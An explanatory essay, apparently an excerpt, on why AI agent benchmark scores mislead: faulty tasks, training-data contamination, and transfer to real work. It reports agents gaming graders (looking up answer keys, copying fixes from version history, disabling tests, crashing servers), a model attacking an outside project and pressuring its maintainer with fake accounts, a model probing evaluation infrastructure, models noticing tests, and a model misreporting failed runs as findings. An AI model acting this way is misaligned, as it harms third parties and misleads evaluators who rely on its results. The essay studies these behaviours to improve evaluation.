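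Some auditors also have an interest in the outcome. Datacurve's audit makes the company's own benchmark look better. OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank and is developing its own evaluations. Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, provides evaluation services to companies whose models it ranks. Independent checks are therefore useful, and the two unaffiliated reviewers of SWE-bench Pro also found many broken tasks.

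Such faults are common even in new tasks that have passed automatic checks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) generated 580 customer-service tasks with emotional customers and used a program to confirm that the reference solutions worked. Human reviewers then checked every task and found that 101 (17%) needed correction before release.

### How faults change a score

Suppose a share *i* of a benchmark's tasks is impossible, a share *e* passes whatever the agent does, and the agent succeeds on a share *p* of the rest. Its expected score is then:

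score = (1 − i − e) × p + e

If 20% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible and 10% pass automatically, an agent that succeeds on 90% of the sound tasks scores 73%, and one that succeeds on 60% scores 52%. These scores are 17 and 8 points too low, so the gap between the agents shrinks from 30 points to 21. An agent that succeeds on 20% of the sound tasks scores 24%, which is 4 points too high.

In this simple case, the faults cannot change the ranking because they affect every agent in the same way. Running the faulty tasks wastes money, and the benchmark is no more precise than a smaller one with only the sound tasks.

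The ranking can change when some agents do better on the faulty tasks than others. One agent may tend to choose the same function names as the project's developers, for example, or may have seen their fix in training. If a share *f* of the tasks is faulty, the agent that is worse on sound tasks ranks first when:

f × (its lead on faulty tasks) > (1 − f) × (its deficit on sound tasks)

If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty, the worse agent can rank first. For example, if agent A passes 80% of the sound tasks and 20% of the faulty ones, and agent B passes 76% and 35%, A scores 62.0% and B scores 63.7%. B needs a lead of only about nine points on the faulty tasks to make up for its four-point deficit on the sound ones. If just 5% of the tasks were faulty, B would need a lead of 76 points.

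Even a small share of faulty tasks can change the ranking of agents with similar scores. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of SWE-bench Verified, which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the tasks without a correct fix. These false passes made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

Testers can also change scores by leaving out tasks that do not run on their machines. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489, and Epoch AI uses 484. A score of 75% on 477 tasks could be anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on all 500, depending on how the agent would have done on the other 23. Readers need to know which tasks each tester left out before comparing scores that are a few points apart.

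### What came after SWE-bench Verified and Pro

When OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, it called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models, because bug reports and tests from real projects were not written for that purpose. It did not recommend another public benchmark. DeepSWE fits OpenAI's description, and by late 2026 it had become one of the main successors. Epoch AI tracks its results, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page has data on 68 systems and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. The top score on LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* list is 79.0%, which Meta reported in October for its model Muse Wonder. The list does not include the scaffold Meta used, so the score may not be comparable with those on the public leaderboard, where every model runs in mini-SWE-agent.

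Terminal-Bench 4.0, from August, covers command-line work. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* page describes a September benchmark with much longer tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another programming language. Agents have up to 20 hours for each task. The benchmark has only 34 tasks, so one faulty task could shift a score by almost three points.

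## Can an agent score well without doing the task?

An agent that tries to do the task and gets it wrong can still pass if the grader is faulty. An agent can also pass without using the skill the task is meant to test. The model may have memorized the solution in training, or the agent may find it during the run. The agent may also satisfy the grader without doing the task, or follow the rules only because the situation looks like a test.

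### Solutions in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated for a model if the model's training data contains the benchmark's tasks or solutions. To check SWE-bench Verified for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the task description, the accepted fix and the tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out details. It could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

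Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash wrote parts of the bug report and the fix, including the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a sentence saying that the web framework Django should not query its database when the username is missing. It produced the accepted two-line fix, which also covers a missing password. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the four lines of code below it.

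Gemini's line numbers are the strongest evidence here, because they are hard to explain by anything but memory. A good programmer could guess most of the Django fix from the hint, though not the part about the password. The lines Opus 4.5 quoted were old code that the fix deleted, and an agent would see them in the project anyway. They show that the model had seen Astropy's source code, but not necessarily the fix.

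An exact copy of a fix does not show that anyone deliberately trained the model on the benchmark, because the fixes are also in the projects' public code. It also does not show how much the score rose, since the model might have solved the task without remembering the fix. OpenAI does not say how many tasks' fixes the models could reproduce. A model that cannot recite a fix may still remember which file it changed or what the developers called a new function. OpenAI found signs that models did better on problems they had seen, because they knew details that the tests required and the descriptions left out. With the same method, there were fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

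### Solutions that the agent finds during the run

An agent with a browser or a command line may be able to look up the solution instead of remembering it. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks for shortcuts and other problems, and checked a sample of the flagged runs by hand. They identified eight cases in which an agent found the answer key to AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. The key was in a research paper online or on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, including this benchmark.

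Kapoor and colleagues also found a leak when they inspected the logs. One of the scaffolds distributed with τ-bench included real benchmark tasks among its worked examples. They had already paid for the runs and had to leave that scaffold out of their analysis.

Coding tasks can contain their own answers. SWE-bench gives the agent a copy of a project from before a fix was made. If the copy includes the later version history, the agent can look up the fix. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose makers reported a score of 81.4%. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the history. Counting those answers as failures would lower its score to about 61%, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

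The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes another case in its *Background*. The company Scale AI caught models searching for the answers to benchmark questions. When it blocked the models' access to the site Hugging Face, their performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may come from losing legitimate material on the site.

### Satisfying the grader but not the task

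Suppose a grader for the refund agent checks only that the customer's complaint is marked as resolved. The agent can pass by closing the complaint without paying. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on a search of CAISI's past transcripts for passes that agents had obtained by cheating, including by looking up answers:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs, at least |
|---|---|---|
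| Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles | Searched the web for answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server instead of using the specified weakness | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are too low to affect a score much, but the last one could easily reverse the ranking of two agents a few points apart if only one of them crashed servers.

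Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to find weaknesses in a benchmark and get the highest score it can without solving any tasks. It scored nearly perfectly on nine of ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws. In some cases, the agent and the grader shared an environment, so the agent could interfere with its own grading.

BenchJack can also help repair a benchmark by alternating between attacks and fixes. On four benchmarks without fundamental design flaws, this reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Within three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit WebArena or OSWorld, although another attacker might still find a way.

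CAISI's results show what agents did when asked to solve the tasks, whereas BenchJack set out to cheat. A benchmark with serious weaknesses can still give useful scores if agents rarely exploit them, but attempts are not always rare. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes using a language model to look for cheating in its own hacking tests. Every model it tested tried to cheat in some runs. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. This figure counts attempts, so it is not comparable with CAISI's figures for successes.

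One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic have made tasks impossible on purpose, so that any pass must come from cheating. According to CAISI, some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating in its own tests, and suspects that the way developers train a model matters a lot.

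### Behaving differently in a test

A refund agent might ask for the required email address when a customer's details look invented, but skip this step with real customers. It would then pass the shop's tests but break the rule in production. The best evidence on this problem comes from safety tests, which an agent passes by doing no harm.

In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project unrelated to its task. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reported that the attack did no real-world harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident with simulated tool results. Each run started from a summary of the agent's earlier work, with added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the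 exercise. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although it usually said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. With a further section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

They then tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so far less often: Opus 5 in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But these models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to raise the possibility that the scenario was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended and respect limits. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs.

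The newer models may have become better at respecting limits, or better at noticing when they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which, because both changed between the same models. Comparing the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't is not enough to settle the question. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 of 100 runs and attacks once, in one of the other ten. Its observed attack rate when it suspects nothing is 10%, but with only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Those ten runs may also differ from the rest in other ways, for example if the most realistic scenarios are also the ones where an attack is hardest.

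The model may also recognise a test without writing this down. Mythos 5 raised the idea of an alignment test unprompted in 2% of runs, but when Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified one. The question may have prompted some of those answers. The UK AI Security Institute separately found that every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real deployment data when asked. To learn whether suspicion affects a model's behaviour, testers could make the same scenarios more or less realistic and see whether attacks become more common as suspicion falls.

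A model that recognises a simulation can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might be more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such behaviour seriously, because in the original incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

### Countermeasures and their gaps

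Private tasks limit leakage, but they do not help if the test environment contains the answer or the grader has a loophole.

Restricting network access prevents agents from looking up answers online, but it can block legitimate work. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes its compromise, in which coding tests run offline, while hacking tests let agents install software and visit a list of approved sites. Different restrictions also make scores harder to compare. CAISI had been allowing internet access on SWE-bench Verified when it learned from other testers' transcripts that they ran the benchmark offline.

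A grader that runs outside the agent's environment is harder for the agent to tamper with. Hidden tests can catch answers written to fit the visible ones, such as the "plausible" solutions that Kapoor and colleagues found agents had hard-coded on two science benchmarks. Running the grader elsewhere does not help if it checks the wrong thing. For example, a grader that only checks whether a server is down would pass an agent that crashed the server, even if the grader ran on another machine.

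Transcript review can catch shortcuts that nobody anticipated, but if a shortcut occurs in 0.3% of runs, a random sample of 100 transcripts has only about a 26% chance of including it. CAISI therefore uses several language models as reviewers, gives them the intended solution and examples of what to look for, and has people check what they flag. It recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can dismiss false alarms but won't see the cases the reviewers miss. Teams also need to review successful runs, which they may skip because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

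Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. When asked in AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often wrote no reasoning about the shortcut, and sometimes they considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. It is even harder to detect when an agent has remembered a fix, because it may look like an agent that found the bug quickly.

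### How to score a run with a shortcut

If a reviewer finds a shortcut in a successful run, testers have to decide how to count that run. METR (2026) faced this problem when estimating GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, but this removed the data for several long tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, as R&D World reported. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

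Counting a cheating run as a failure underrates an agent that could have done the task properly, counting it as a success rewards the shortcut, and leaving it out changes the mix of tasks. Where possible, testers can close the loophole and run the task again. Anthropic did this after finding 11 unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. With the leaked answers blocked, the agents still answered eight of the 11 questions correctly, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, five of 11 answers remained correct. Only the second run could show that many of the shortcuts had not affected the score.

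### When is a shortcut a legitimate solution?

AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. CAISI's definition is broader and includes exploiting any gap between what a task is intended to measure and how testers implemented it, even if the agent broke no rule. CAISI considers whether the score still measures the intended skill, regardless of what the agent understood about the rules.

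The two definitions can lead to different verdicts on the same action. An engineer who finds that a newer version of a library already fixes a bug should probably use it. An agent that does the same in SWE-bench Verified has behaved sensibly if nothing in the instructions forbids it, but its pass is weak evidence that it can fix a bug nobody has fixed before. The airline loophole Claude Opus 4.5 found is harder to classify, because the agent solved the customer's problem with its own reasoning.

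Testers can avoid some of these disputes by stating the rules in advance. CAISI originally told agents not to look up more information about the weakness they were supposed to exploit, although human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it. CAISI now tells agents that they may download the source code but may not look up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks, and that crashing the server by other means counts as a failure. It recommends enforcing such rules during grading, because otherwise an agent that ignores them can outscore one that follows them.

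## Does a benchmark score predict performance at real work?

Even if a benchmark's tasks are sound and the agent takes no shortcuts, the score measures performance only on those tasks. An agent that scores 70% may succeed much more or less often at a company's own work, but the benchmark may still correctly predict that it will do better there than an agent that scored 50%.

A benchmark can forecast the success rate itself only if its tasks resemble those of the intended use, its agent has the same tools and permissions, and it judges success as users do. The shop tasks in τ-bench resemble the refund agent's work but differ on all three points. The simulated customers are easier to deal with than real people. The agent changes the records itself, whereas a real shop may have staff approve each refund. τ-bench passes an agent that leaves the database in the right state, while the people running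 a real shop care whether the customer has to write in again.

### Tasks that a program can check

Benchmark builders need to grade thousands of runs, so they prefer tasks that a program can grade, which narrows what they measure. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and the bug reports behind them. It includes only pull requests that the project accepted and that also changed its tests. This excludes work that nobody writes tests for, such as documentation, and requests that the maintainers turned down, where the right response was to leave the code alone. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark mainly shows whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known Python projects. The agent also works alone, although OpenAI points out that many of the original changes came out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors.

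A model judge can grade a wider range of tasks than a program can, but only tasks where it can check the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a fake 3D render by GPT-5.5 that a grader could catch only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry. A model that can't reliably operate the software can't be relied on to do this. The center therefore uses human graders, which limits how many runs it can check.

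### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the results of SWE-bench's tests with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. METR had four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 bugs. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted each one or asked for changes, as in their normal work, except that they ignored missing tests.

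Maintainers disagree with one another about what good code is. To allow for this, METR gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

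Some of these rejections were about style or project conventions, but others were for patches that broke other code or did not fix the bug. The result was much the same when METR counted any patch the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so objections to final details do not explain the gap.

The maintainers' reviews also showed a difference between models that the test scores did not. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same number of passing patches (60, 61 and 63), but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, which would matter to a team that has to maintain the code.

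METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so current models may do better.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Another way to check benchmark scores is to give agents an organisation's real work and judge the results by its standards. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from February 2026, argues for doing this regularly with tasks that people actually do. Researcher Anson Ho, who wrote it, tried this with parts of his own job, and the agents failed every task.

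Epoch AI repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about as much background as a new employee would get, and made one attempt without help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it, so the score does not mean that the models could do 65% of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic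 check that the experiment had run and produced a report might well have passed this work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest leaders of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. None of the six met the standard for an employee.

The test is small, covers one employer and leaves out some work that AI can already do. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. The standard may also be strict. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written fixes that projects had already merged, so employees may not always meet every criterion either.

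### What happens to the output in use

If agents can write much more code, we might expect companies to ship much more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for hosting code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the week of adoption may have been using it privately.

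Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. Four app marketplaces also had more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of the work combines output from the stage before with human effort, such as review. If output from the earlier stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by:

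gain = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the earlier stage rises by 1%, and σ measures how easily that input can replace human effort. The paper estimates σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. A benchmark could therefore measure code-writing skill perfectly and still be a poor guide to how much more software a company will release.

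The GitHub data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. After ten months, pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times the earlier level. The study attributes a factor of about 1.46 to AI, based on comparisons between developers and their colleagues in the same month.

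The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring about quality. But over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers who look less closely may find fewer changes to reverse.

The gain also depended on the age of the code. When developers started using AI, their output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% rise could be due to chance. The developers and tools were the same, so a benchmark built from new projects could have misled a team that mostly maintains old ones.

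Neither study tests a benchmark directly, because neither compares models with different scores on the same work. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, the tools changed along with the models, and people corrected the results. The company's logs also do not record which model a developer used. The closest thing to a test was Anthropic's release of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had looked like large advances in benchmarks and reviews. After each release, AI users showed no detectably larger gain than colleagues who did not use AI. But only 36 developers were still working without AI by the second release, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also could not detect improvements that reached everyone at once. A direct test would require a company to assign models with known scores to its developers at random and compare how much of their work it accepted.

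### One general ability, or a widening gap?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmark scores will increasingly overstate progress at real work.

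The opposing view is that scores on different benchmarks rise together because they reflect a general ability, which also helps with work that no benchmark covers. Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave a careful version of this view in a February 2026 report on benchmarks of economically valuable tasks. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, they concluded that progress on these benchmarks will go along with economic usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI can take over whole jobs.

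There is good evidence that models' abilities at different tasks rise together. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on both the general Epoch Capabilities Index and its cybersecurity version. Mantell and Stewart report that leading models also improved at the video game *Slay the Spire*, which is far from office work. In six months, the models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. On Epoch AI's own tasks, the leading closed models did better than the open-weight ones, which also trail on benchmarks.

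There is also good evidence of a gap. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. In METR's study, the models' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test score. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to about four points, with a standard error of 12.

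The two views are compatible if a general ability determines the approximate ranking of agents and the kind of task determines how often they succeed. An overall ranking then helps tell strong models from weak ones, but not choose between two with similar scores. For example, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

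The choice of fields can therefore determine which model comes first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to be worth their price, such as chip design and quantitative trading. They did not include customer service, so the shop would learn little from a small lead on that benchmark.

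### Choosing a model for the refund agent

Suppose model A scores 67% on a public customer-service benchmark and model B scores 64%, each with a margin of error of three points. The shop then runs both in its own scaffold, five times on each of its 30 tasks. A passes 117 of the 150 trials (78%) and B passes 126 (84%). B passes two more trials than A on each of five tasks, one more on each of three tasks and two fewer on each of two tasks. They tie on the other 20.

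A's public lead is 3 ± 4 points, and B's lead on the shop's tasks, compared task by task, is 6 ± 7 points. Neither result establishes which model is better. The two results differ by nine points, with a margin of about eight, so the reversal is probably not just luck. Something about the shop's tasks, tools or scaffold seems to suit B. A may well be better at the airline bookings or telephone faults that the public benchmark covers, so the reversal doesn't make that benchmark wrong.

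If the shop had to choose immediately, its own tasks would be the better guide. But it should first check where each model did better. Suppose the two tasks on which A led were both ordinary valid claims, which make up 80% of the shop's real requests:

| Type of request | Tasks in the suite | Share of real requests | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary valid claims | 7 | 80% | A, by 11 points |
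| Everything else | 23 | 20% | B, by 11 points |
| All, counting each task equally | 30 | – | B, by 6 points |
| All, weighted by real requests | 30 | 100% | A, by 7 points |

Weighting the results by real traffic puts A ahead again. That lead depends on only two tasks, so the shop should write more scenarios with ordinary claims and run both models on them. Even if A stays ahead, B may be the better choice if A's failures include paying claims that the policy excludes.

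If the models' scores are still close, price and speed can decide between them. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested 17 models on 21 tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each passed 58 runs, but Fable 5.1 was cheaper ($75 versus $120) and faster (5.4 minutes per run versus 9.7).

A live trial would show how the models do with real customers, including on requests that no scenario covers. The shop could assign each new request to A or B at random. Staff would check every decision before it takes effect, without knowing which model made it. This must include refusals, because a customer who is wrongly denied a refund may give up. The shop could also count how many customers write in again and how long staff spend on corrections, which the test database doesn't record.

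If A handles 90% of requests correctly and B 93%, the trial needs about 1,350 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If A handles only 87%, about 390 per model are enough. Even a model that made no double payments in 1,350 requests could still have a true rate of one in 450. The trial would also test the models only with staff checking their work, so the shop would need further evidence before letting either model pay customers on its own.
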